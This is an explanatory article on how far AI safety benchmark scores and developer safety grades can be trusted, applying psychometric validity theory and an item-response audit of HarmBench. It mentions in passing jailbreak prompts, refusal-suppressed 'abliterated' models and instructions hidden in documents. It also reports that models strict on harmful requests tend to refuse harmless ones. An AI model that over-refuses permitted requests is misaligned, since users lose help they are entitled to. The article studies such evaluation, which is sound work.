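# Validity and interpretation of AI safety evaluation scores and developer safety ratings

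## What a safety score is and what makes its interpretation valid

An AI safety score is a number that summarizes how a model behaved on a set of test prompts or tasks. A developer safety rating is a grade that an outside body gives to a company that builds such models, based on its practices and what it publishes about them. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that people already rely on safety scores in developers' model documentation, auditors' advice on deployment, and risk assessment under the EU AI Act. The methods for judging how much to rely on a score come mostly from psychometrics, the field that developed around intelligence tests, school examinations and personality questionnaires. Its central term is validity, the degree to which evidence and argument support a particular interpretation or use of a score.

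### A score and a grade

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, publishes safety scores for language models. One of its five datasets is HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts, or items, that try to get a model to do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or write misinformation. Two other language models rate each answer on a five-point scale. HELM averages the two ratings, then averages across all items to get the model's HarmBench score. It averages the scores from the five datasets to get the overall safety score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) counted an item as passed only when both raters gave full marks. By this rule, the 81 models on the leaderboard passed 67% of the HarmBench items on average.

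One example of a grade is the C+ that Anthropic received in the summer 2025 AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. It was the highest grade among the seven companies. A panel of experts assessed evidence about each company in several domains, and the institute combined their marks.

A score's construct is the attribute it should measure. For HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues propose "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. For the C+, the construct would be something like the quality of a company's safety practices. Both are composite scores, which combine many numbers into one. But HarmBench rates a model and the C+ rates a company, and a careful company can release a model that is easy to misuse. For this sort of reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting a model's capability,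 its behaviour and its developer's disclosures separately. A judge is whoever or whatever decides how safe a response is, together with the instructions for deciding.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement under comparable conditions gives the same result. An observed score is usually treated as a stable part plus random error, and reliability is defined as the stable part's share of the variance in scores. Truong and Koyejo (2026) apply this to AI in their textbook *AI Measurement Science*, where the stable part is the lasting difference between models. They call its share of the variance the generalizability coefficient.

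Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. If the error is random, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 therefore cannot correlate above 0.7 with the incidents it should predict, however well its items were chosen. Even a highly reliable score can have low validity, which *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) describes as systematic error. This error consistently shifts scores away from the quantity of interest, and repeating the test does not remove it. For example, a judge that favors the first answer it reads will do so on every run, and Truong and Koyejo give this position bias as a case of error that reliability analysis cannot catch.

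### Two accounts of validity

Samuel Messick, the psychologist who did most to shape the current orthodoxy on validity, held that validity belongs to an inference from a test score, or to a use of the score, and comes in degrees (Hathcoat, 2013, *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*). On his view, tests themselves are neither valid nor invalid, though textbooks often call a test valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The idea goes back at least to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick also counted the consequences of testing as part of validity, and allowed that some constructs are useful without matching anything real.

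Michael Kane turned this outlook into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes down the inferences that lead from the score to the conclusion, and from the conclusion to any decision. They then test each inference, along with the plausible rival explanations. Hathcoat illustrates this with a set of twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. Interpreting the result as achievement in one course requires fairly simple evidence, such as a check that the questions match the syllabus. Much more evidence is needed to interpret it as aptitude for statistics, or to use it to place students in programmes.

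Using a refusal score to justify releasing a model might require assuming that the judge rated the answers correctly, that the test items represent a wider class of harmful requests, that the model responds to such requests the same way when real users make them, and that the refusal rate is high enough for release. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a stricter version of the textbook definition. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A test can therefore be valid whether or not anyone has gathered evidence for it, and its usefulness and consequences are separate matters. Validation studies usually rely on correlations with other tests, but on this account those matter much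 less than a theory of how the attribute produces the responses. Their model example, as Hathcoat summarizes it, is a task in which children predict which way a loaded balance will tip. Psychologists know which strategies children use at different ages, so they can design items that a child using a given strategy will tend to get wrong.

Hathcoat complains that Borsboom and colleagues say little about how to establish the causal claim in general. This is easier with language models in one respect, because researchers can alter the attribute and see whether the score changes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 models on five safety benchmarks, including three "abliterated" models, whose makers had edited the weights to suppress refusal. They ranked the models under different combinations of prompts and judges, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe. This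 is decent evidence that refusal affects these scores. It is weaker evidence that refusal explains the gap between two ordinary models, because nobody has suppressed refusal in those models and the order kept changing in the middle of the ranking.

### Where the accounts disagree

Borsboom's and Kane's accounts of validity lead to different judgments of HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues, who work from Borsboom's conditions, found that no single attribute accounts for which items models pass, and concluded that the score cannot be read as a measure of harmful refusal. Someone following Kane would ask what the score is used for, and would see no objection in this finding if the score is used only to claim that one model complied with fewer of these prompts than another. Stewart and colleagues also accept that narrower claims about particular behaviours can still hold, and that a composite score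 may be good enough for ranking overall safety.

Taken literally, Borsboom's two conditions do not quite imply the stricter verdict either. They require that refusal exist and affect the scores, but they allow other things to affect the scores too. Stewart and colleagues add the requirement that one attribute alone drive the responses, which is reasonable when people use a single number to say which model refuses more. The formula about reliability has a similar problem, because a very noisy test can satisfy both of Borsboom's conditions and would then be valid but imprecise.

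Suppose instead that a benchmark does isolate refusal, and a hospital uses it to choose a chatbot for medical advice. The test meets Borsboom's conditions, so on his account it is valid and the hospital has made a bad choice of test. Messick and Kane would call this use invalid, because a high refusal rate is little evidence that the advice is correct, and refusing to discuss overdoses may do harm.

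*Design*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, gives a harder case. Suppose that careful training makes a model safe and, separately, makes it pass safety benchmarks. The benchmark will then predict safety, and a buyer could use that correlation to make a reasonable argument of Kane's type. But safety does not cause the scores, so by Borsboom's standard the benchmark does not measure safety. This matters when a developer finds a way to raise the score without the careful training, because the correlation then breaks. An argument of Kane's type could list this possibility as a rival explanation, but only if somebody thinks of it. Borsboom's standard requires asking from the start whether safety causes the scores.

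The developer's grade has the weakest claim to validity under the causal account. It is hard to believe that a hidden attribute of a company causes it both to publish a whistleblowing policy and to run dangerous-capability tests, the way a fever causes both a flush and a high thermometer reading. The practices seem to make up what the graders have in mind, in which case the grade summarizes them and doesn't measure an attribute in Borsboom's sense. The grade may still be defensible for a stated purpose, such as comparing how much companies disclose.

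AI researchers tend to draw on both sides. Truong and Koyejo hold that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes differences in the responses. They also hold that response data alone cannot establish this, since quite different causal structures can produce the same answers, so they rely on many kinds of evidence, much as Messick would. It seems sensible to apply Borsboom's question to any claim that model A has more of some attribute than model B, and to require Kane's chain as well when deciding whether to release a model.

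### From a concept to a number

Some scores are hard to interpret because nobody defined the construct before writing the items. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from political science that separates four levels. The background concept is the broad and often disputed set of meanings people give a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, specific enough to determine which observable things count. The measurement instrument is the set of tools and procedures for observing them, including annotators, guidelines, classifiers and aggregation rules. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

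Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematize it, a team might limit the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then use linguistics to define which patterns count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in an output is the number of times these patterns occur. The team then builds an instrument by choosing annotators (linguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers), writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and running pilots. Finally, it applies the instrument to a sample of outputs to obtain the measurements.

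The scheme is useful because it separates two kinds of complaint. If disabled readers object that the list leaves out calling people with disabilities "inspirational", they are disputing the definition, which requires no technical knowledge. If an audit finds a bug that drops one pattern from the total, the problem is in the instrument rather than the definition. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers usually jump from the background concept straight to the instrument, which makes the two complaints hard to tell apart. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, have only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who labelled the data had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as one.

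Benchmarks often lack an agreed definition of what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% defined what they were supposed to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness".

### Kinds of evidence

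Content evidence concerns whether a test's items cover the important parts of the construct and leave out what does not belong. A refusal test with no prompts about self-harm has a gap in coverage. A test that models fail because they cannot produce the required answer format is measuring something irrelevant. Experts can check content by reading the items, without any scores.

Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement with measures of different constructs. Wallach and colleagues would compare their counts of demeaning text with a classifier that looks for the same patterns, and expect a close match. They would also compare the counts with a measure of hostile text in general. Some overlap is natural, but if the two were nearly identical, the instrument would probably be detecting general hostility.

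Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied a version of this check to real safety benchmarks whose harm categories come from the usage policies of major AI providers. For each category, they measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the models on that harm (convergent correlation) and how similarly one benchmark ranks them across different harms (discriminant correlation). If "privacy" means the same thing in every benchmark, two privacy tests should agree with each other more than a privacy test agrees with the fraud test in the same benchmark. The convergent correlation was higher in only four of ten categories. Fraud and adult content did comparatively well, while privacy, political campaigning and hate did not. The analysis is exploratory and covers only 13 models, so the exact count may not replicate. The result is still a reason for caution when comparing "privacy" results from two benchmarks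 because their labels match.

Predictive evidence shows that scores forecast something outside the test, such as complaints or misuse after release. It is one kind of criterion evidence, which also includes agreement with a trusted measure taken at the same time. Hathcoat describes a long-standing problem with criterion evidence, which is that the outcome used as the criterion needs validating too, and so does whatever validates it. For example, counts of harmful incidents depend on who reported them and what those people considered harmful.

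Authors use different terms for validity, and some also include external validity (whether a result carries over to other settings) and consequential validity (the effects of using the score). Only 53% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measures its construct. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, treats statistical checks as necessary but insufficient, since establishing what a benchmark measures also requires theory and domain knowledge.

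### One score, three claims

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim and work back to the evidence. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be observed directly, such as accuracy on a certain kind of question, or a construct, such as reasoning. They then ask whether the test measured that same thing and, if not, whether the score bears on it directly or only through another construct. The wider the gap between what was measured and what is claimed, the more evidence the claim needs. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. High accuracy on GPQA supports the claim that a system can answer such questions, but gives weaker support to a claim about scientific questions in general and very little to one about general reasoning.

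The same approach works for a safety result. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 0.95 for refusals on a test of 400 harmful prompts.

The narrowest reading is that the model refuses about 95% of requests like these. The test measured this directly, so the claim rests mainly on content evidence and reliability. If the 400 prompts were drawn at random from a defined class of requests, sampling error alone would put the true rate between roughly 0.93 and 0.97, but Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17% of benchmarks. The judge needs checking as well. A judge that accepts every refusal but also passes half of the harmful answers would report 0.95 for a model that refused 90% of the time, which halves the apparent failure rate. A few hundred human ratings, weighted towards answers that the judge passed, would help considerably in detecting such errors.

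A broader reading is that the model will refuse harmful requests from the public. This behavior is observable, but the test did not measure it. Real users write in other languages, hide the request in a story and try again when the model declines. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, which is another reason to measure the success rate directly. Predictive evidence would show that, across a number of models, those with higher test scores also refuse more harmful requests in logged traffic or under persistent attack.

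Such evidence is hard to get when models' scores are close together. On three other HELM Safety datasets that deal with harmful requests, Stewart and colleagues found that the average model passed 92 to 94% of the items and hardly any model failed more than a few. A score of 0.95 on these datasets is close to average, and scores vary too little between models to reveal a correlation with anything else.

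The broadest interpretation of the score is that the model is safe. Safety is a construct, so this interpretation requires every kind of validity evidence. Someone has to define the parts of safety and explain how refusal relates to the others, such as giving sound medical advice or staying within its permissions as an agent. The score should rise and fall with other good measures of safety. It should also be distinct from measures of related constructs, which is a problem for a refusal rate alone because a model that declined every request, including harmless ones, would score 1.00. The evidence should also cover the consequences of using the score, such as developers training towards the number once buyers start to ask for it.

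This requires what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, which is a set of stated, testable links among constructs and between constructs and observations. Psychologists have sketched one for human intelligence that links factors such as working memory to sub-tests of arithmetic and matrix puzzles. Salaudeen and colleagues write that AI constructs still lack an explicit network of this kind.

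## What test items cover and whether they measure one attribute

A safety score can reflect only the harms that someone thought to test for. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people are aware of the risk being tested and whether they understand it. They classed 170 (81%) as tests of "known knowns", meaning harms that the benchmark's makers had already identified. These benchmarks use fixed prompts, such as a list of familiar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 look for new ways to trigger a familiar harm, for instance with software that keeps rewriting a prompt until it gets past the model's safeguards. Five test problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers rarely check, such as poor performance on inputs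 unlike the training data. Only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated.

Some of this imbalance comes from the test format, because a standardized test needs fixed items and it is hard to write one for a harm nobody has imagined. But readers of a score need to know what the test leaves out, and only 72 of the 210 benchmarks included an explicit description of these gaps.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. On such a test, a model that fails five items by writing insults gets the same score as a model that fails five by explaining how to make a nerve agent. Safety engineers usually define risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, and a pass rate leaves severity out. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels by citing earlier research, industry standards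 or usage policies. 143 of the benchmarks test a single exchange. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative, but the margins are large enough that modest coding errors would not change the overall findings.

Coverage looks even worse when measured against a regulator's list of risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 62% of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with hallucination and 31% with unreliable performance. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI research. These gaps are less alarming given that well over half of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that wasn't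 designed to detect self-replication. The result is a good reason not to offer general benchmarks as evidence about loss of control, but it doesn't show that loss of control goes untested.

Purpose-built tests exist, especially for agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending email or running code. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 of these tests and found that they addressed ten kinds of risk broadly but often shallowly, with more coverage of attacks from outside than of problems arising within the agent. They then ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.10, which is no more than chance would produce. The four benchmarks cover different risks, including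 harmful requests from users and malicious instructions hidden in documents. Perhaps each one measures its own risk well, but models that handle one risk well don't handle the others well. In that case "agent safety" is a name for several attributes, and an average over them needs careful interpretation.

### How benchmark makers choose their items

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, including both capability and safety tests, with about 8% on alignment. Besides the contested definitions described earlier, they found weak sampling. About 12% of the benchmarks took their items entirely from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's results on them are a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.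 A refusal test assembled from well-known jailbreaks would have a similar problem, because developers have had time to train against them.

Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers have no direct way to tell whether a two-point gap between models is noise. These percentages are somewhat rough, because one reviewer coded most of the papers and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people coded (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a major conference.

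Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. They ask benchmark makers to define what they are measuring, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, sample items representatively, explain any reuse of older datasets, check whether items have leaked into training data, report uncertainty, analyse the errors models make, and justify the claim that the test measures what it is supposed to. In the first part, they also ask makers to identify any sub-components and measure each separately. HarmBench has obvious sub-components because it mixes three types of request, but HELM Safety reports one number for all of them. Stewart and colleagues used statistics to examine whether that number can stand for a single attribute.

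### What is left to audit in HELM Safety

When Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) launched the *HELM Safety* leaderboard with 24 models, they wrote that it could not designate models as safe because it did not cover all risks. They added that the top scores already suggested saturation, meaning that nearly all models score near the maximum. Stewart and colleagues used the version available in June 2026. Of the four datasets on which language-model judges rate how harmful the answers are, they kept only HarmBench, where the average score was 67%. They set aside AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts in XSTest because nearly every model passes them. These three datasets may still distinguish between weak models, but they reveal little about how the others differ, which is one reason to revise a test.

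HarmBench had 398 usable items. In 199 "standard" items, the user asks directly for something harmful. In 99 "contextual" items, the request comes with a passage of background. In the other 100, the user asks the model to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or a passage from a book. HarmBench also sorts the items into seven topics, including cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical or biological harm.

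If models do well on standard items and badly on contextual ones, the two types may measure different attributes, or they may measure the same attribute with the contextual items being harder. Item response theory can distinguish these explanations, which pass rates alone cannot, because it uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate each item's difficulty and each model's underlying level together.

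The main version in the audit is the two-parameter logistic model. It gives the probability that language model *i* passes item *j* as:

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

- Yᵢⱼ is 1 if the model passes the item and 0 if it fails.
- θᵢ (theta) is the model's level on the attribute, in this case its tendency to refuse harmful requests.
- bⱼ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. A model whose level equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing.
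- aⱼ is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of passing rises as a model's level increases past the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model's level is one unit above an item's difficulty. If the item's discrimination is 2, the model passes with probability 0.88. If the discrimination is 0.5, the probability is only 0.62, because passing that item depends less on the attribute. Nobody knows these values in advance, so a program adjusts them together until the predicted probabilities fit the table of passes and failures. An item that every model passes contributes nothing to the estimates, since it fits any level above its difficulty equally well.

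The formula assumes that each language model has only one θ, so two models with the same θ must have the same chance of passing any given item, though items can differ in difficulty and discrimination. If one of these models is good at refusing to reproduce lyrics and the other is good at refusing to write malware, no choice of difficulties will make the formula fit both. The multidimensional version gives each model several values of θ, one for each attribute, and adds up the a(θ − b) terms before applying σ.

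### One dimension or several

Adding dimensions always allows a closer fit to the data at hand, so Stewart and colleagues tested predictions on data left out of the fitting. They hid a random fifth of the cells in the table of 81 models and 398 items, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden cells. They did this five times with different cells hidden. They measured error by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result, so lower is better. For comparison, predicting a 67% chance of passing for every cell would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

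| Statistical model | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One dimension, all items equally discriminating | 0.330 |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten unnamed dimensions | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three named dimensions (standard, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 |
| Seven named dimensions (harm topics) | 0.255 |

The large drop from 0.470 to 0.258 is the wrong comparison. The equal-discrimination model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so a well-fitted two-parameter model should match the training data at least as closely. Judging from the in-sample statistics that Stewart and colleagues report, their two-parameter model matched the data far worse. The fitting procedure probably went wrong, which would make 0.470 weak evidence about whether one dimension is enough.

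The fair comparison is with 0.322, and Stewart and colleagues use it for their main claim. The version that produced this figure gives every item a minimum chance of being passed, a feature psychometricians introduced to handle guessing in multiple-choice exams. It may help here because a judge who is lenient on certain items could also produce such a minimum, as Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They tried the feature on eight safety benchmarks and found that, on one measure, it improved the fit only for HarmBench.

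Three named dimensions did better than this version in all five trials with fewer estimated parameters (1,039 against 1,275), so added complexity doesn't explain the result. The advantage of using three dimensions also holds when the formula is changed to treat all items as equally discriminating. In that case, going from one dimension to three reduces the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

The log-loss of 0.322 with one dimension corresponds to giving the actual outcome a typical probability of 72%, and the log-loss of 0.258 with three dimensions corresponds to 77%. Compared with predicting 67% everywhere, one dimension achieves about five-sixths of the log-loss improvement that three dimensions do. HarmBench therefore has a strong common component, plus a smaller amount of structure that a single score doesn't reflect.

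A model's levels on standard and contextual items correlate at 0.785. Copyright, the third dimension, is more separate, with correlations of 0.451 and 0.603 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues explain this plausibly by noting that whether a model reproduces a song depends largely on whether it memorized the song during training. A model that never learned the lyrics will pass the item without refusing.

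Two models with the same HarmBench score can fail on very different items. For example, one model might refuse every dangerous request but reproduce all 100 copyrighted texts, while another reproduces none of the texts but complies with 100 dangerous requests. Both would pass 298 of the 398 items and get the same score. Real models are less extreme, but copyright items make up a quarter of the test, so they can easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

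Stewart and colleagues also dropped the copyright items and tested whether the other 298, the standard and contextual items, measure one attribute. Two dimensions still predicted slightly better than one in all five trials, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. Part of this small gap may also come from fitting problems, because the one-dimensional model was again the two-parameter model that had fitted so badly on the full set. Stewart and colleagues say the result doesn't establish two distinct constructs. A reader who wants a single refusal score from HarmBench could reasonably use these 298 items and treat the score as approximate.

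### Whether refusal holds together elsewhere

Evidence from another dataset suggests that refusal is close to a single attribute. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 61 model configurations the prompts in MultiJail, which cover 18 kinds of harm in ten languages, and collected ten answers to each. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions behind many correlated responses. Each dimension's eigenvalue reflects how much of the variation that dimension accounts for. By a common rule of thumb, a test is one-dimensional enough if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second. The ratio for MultiJail was 7.37, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that models refuse prompts about different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. The ratio for a second dataset, XSafety, was 3.31, which they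 call borderline.

This conflicts less with the HarmBench audit than it seems to. The rule of thumb tests whether one dimension dominates, whereas Stewart and colleagues tested whether further dimensions add anything, and one dimension can dominate while others still add something. The correlations among the three HarmBench dimensions would pass the same rule, since their first eigenvalue is about 3.9 times the second, though this comparison is rough because the rule is meant for items, not dimensions. The 61 configurations in the other study also include the same models run at several randomness settings, so they are less varied than 61 different models would be.

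The case for a single attribute is much weaker when a score combines whole benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's level on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common dimensions across 134 models. One dimension explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They called the three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they treat these names as summaries and are confident only that there are at least two dimensions. HarmBench and another refusal benchmark, SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, so running both adds little. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Both refusal benchmarks correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering these harmless requests.

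Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar lack of unity at a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models alike. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not, with many correlations near zero or negative. The scoring format sometimes mattered more than the topic. For example, one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers. Two benchmarks also predicted each other's results better if both used a language model as judge, and after accounting for this, a shared topic no longer improved the prediction.

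HELM Safety's fifth dataset, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. It asks questions such as whether the man or the woman in a passage is strong when the passage does not say, and the correct answer is that the question cannot be answered. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. They do not conclude from this that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because low correlations between bias tests could also mean that "bias" covers several real and separate problems.

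### When the same level gives different results

The second test in the HarmBench audit checks for differential item functioning, which occurs when test-takers from two groups, matched on the attribute being measured, have different chances of passing an item. Psychometricians developed the method to find exam questions that are unfair to some group of students. The groups must be matched because one developer's models may simply refuse more overall, which doesn't indicate a problem with the items. But if the score depends only on refusal, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same level of refusal should be equally likely to pass each item.

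Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated level, and within each band counted how many models from each developer passed and failed the item. They combined the bands with a standard formula, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

A and B are the numbers of passes and failures for one developer in a band, and C and D are those for the other. N is the number of models in the band, and the sums run over the three bands. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If there were a single band with ten models from each developer, and eight of the first developer's models and five of the second's passed, the ratio would be (8 × 5) / (2 × 5) = 4.

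With 398 items and so few models, some ratios will be large by chance. To set a cutoff, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 tables of results in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged a real item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of these. They flagged 13 items when models were matched on the single HarmBench score, but only one when models were matched separately on standard, contextual and copyright items.

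Averaging across item types can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose one developer's models are better on copyright and the other's are better on contextual requests. If models from the two developers are matched on total score, copyright items will seem to favor the first developer and contextual items the second. Matching the models on copyright score alone removes the discrepancy for copyright items, and matching them on contextual score does the same for contextual items.

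This explanation is somewhat circular, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. The separate levels come from the items being tested, so matching on them can hide real differences between developers. The fall from 13 flags to one also makes the change look more complete than it was. Stewart and colleagues also report a looser cutoff, which compares each item only with its own simulated results and should flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance. At that cutoff, matching on the single score flagged 94 items, and matching on the three separate scores flagged 50 in total. Separating the item types therefore removed more than half of the excess over chance but left much of it unexplained. Some of the remainder may be specific to topics. When the audit instead matched models within each of the seven topics, two cybercrime items were still flagged at the strict cutoff.

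The same test compared closed models, which averaged 0.776, with models whose weights are openly available, which averaged 0.507. Despite this large gap, at the strict cutoff it flagged no items as working differently for the two groups.

Flagged items are not always faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 English and mathematics items from American school tests and found that many words associated with differential functioning came from minor topics that the test designers had deliberately included. HarmBench's copyright items were also included deliberately, and the problem arises when scores are averaged. But when Zhang and colleagues examined translated prompts in MultiJail that were unexpectedly hard or easy in one language, they found that some were severely mistranslated. Differences between languages can also affect far more items than the 13 in HarmBench.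 On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that an average of 48% of the tested items functioned differently from their English versions.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The main weakness of the HarmBench audit is its sample. It uses the 81 models that HELM happened to include, the newest from November 2025. Many are closely related, and some entries are the same model with and without extended reasoning. Psychometric methods usually assume that test-takers are independent, but models from one developer share training data and methods, so a quirk of one training process can appear in a dozen models' results and look like a general pattern. Stewart and colleagues note that this may inflate the number of items flagged in comparisons between developers. It could also create some of the extra dimensions,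 because the hidden answers came from models whose other answers, and those of related models, were still available for prediction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a stricter check on their eight benchmarks, predicting the answers of models they had left out entirely, and one dimension still did clearly worse than two or three. That supports the general finding about combined safety scores, but not the particular split within HarmBench.

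The scoring adds further uncertainty. Since a pass required full marks from both language-model judges, an answer that refused but gave one useful detail counted the same as full compliance. If the judges misread how one developer's models partially refuse, the table will include that error. HarmBench's makers used a trained classifier instead, and the audit did not repeat the analysis with it. The results apply to HarmBench as HELM scores it, and a different judge or threshold could change both the dimensions and the flagged items.

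Even so, the separation of copyright from the rest is fairly convincing, because statistics from several formulas support it and there is a good independent reason to expect it. The separation between standard and contextual requests is so small that it might not appear in a new set of models.

### What a composite score is still good for

A composite score does not have to measure one attribute to be useful. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not correlate with one another. Nobody thinks a single hidden attribute causes all five, but the total is useful because each sign matters to the baby's condition and a baby with a low total needs attention. A safety composite can be defended similarly, as a way to rank models overall. Stewart and colleagues point out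 that such a ranking cannot show that the higher-ranked model is safer in any particular respect.

This defence depends on the choice of components and weights. The five Apgar signs and their equal weights were chosen deliberately, whereas the weight of each category in HarmBench follows from how many items it has. Copyright has 100 items, chemical and biological harm has 56, and harassment has 25. Reproducing a song therefore counts as much as helping with a chemical weapon, and copyright as a whole counts for more than chemical and biological harm. HELM Safety's overall average nominally gives its five datasets equal weight, but most models do about equally well on the saturated ones, so the differences between models come largely from HarmBench, BBQ and the harmless prompts in XSTest. These weights carry over to any assessment that uses the overall ranking, including the Future of Life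 Institute's company grades.

Statistical coherence is a poor guide to choosing a composite score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and found that the components partly cancelled out, with a mean correlation of −0.18. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the score, the mean correlation rose to 0.78 and 25 well-chosen items reproduced the ranking almost perfectly. The reversed composite is a much better measure of a single attribute, strictness, but a bad measure of what most buyers want, which is a model that refuses to help build a bomb and still explains how to kill a frozen computer process. Buyers would learn more from separate scores for harmful and harmless requests.

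## How judges, prompts and test conditions change a model's score

A test that covers the right harms can still give very different scores when its prompts, its judge or the software around the model change. The margin of error sometimes reported with a score covers only a small part of this variation.

### What the margin of error covers

On HELM Safety, the average model passes 67% of HarmBench's roughly 400 items. Suppose one model has exactly this score, and that the items are a random sample from a larger class of harmful requests. The standard error is then:

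√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.67 × 0.33 / 400) ≈ 0.0235

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.6 percentage points, in each direction. The model's pass rate over the whole class could plausibly be between 62% and 72%. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many items.

Comparisons between two models are more precise when both answer the same items, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. If the models get different results on a fifth of the items, the interval for the gap between their scores is about ±4.4 points, compared with ±6.5 if each had answered its own sample. A three-point lead on HarmBench is within the margin of error either way.

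The formula treats the items as independent, so it overstates the precision of a test with many near-identical prompts. If a test of 400 prompts consisted of 100 groups of four near-identical ones, its interval could be as wide as ±9 points. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a capability leaderboard and found that results on some items stayed correlated even after they accounted for the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

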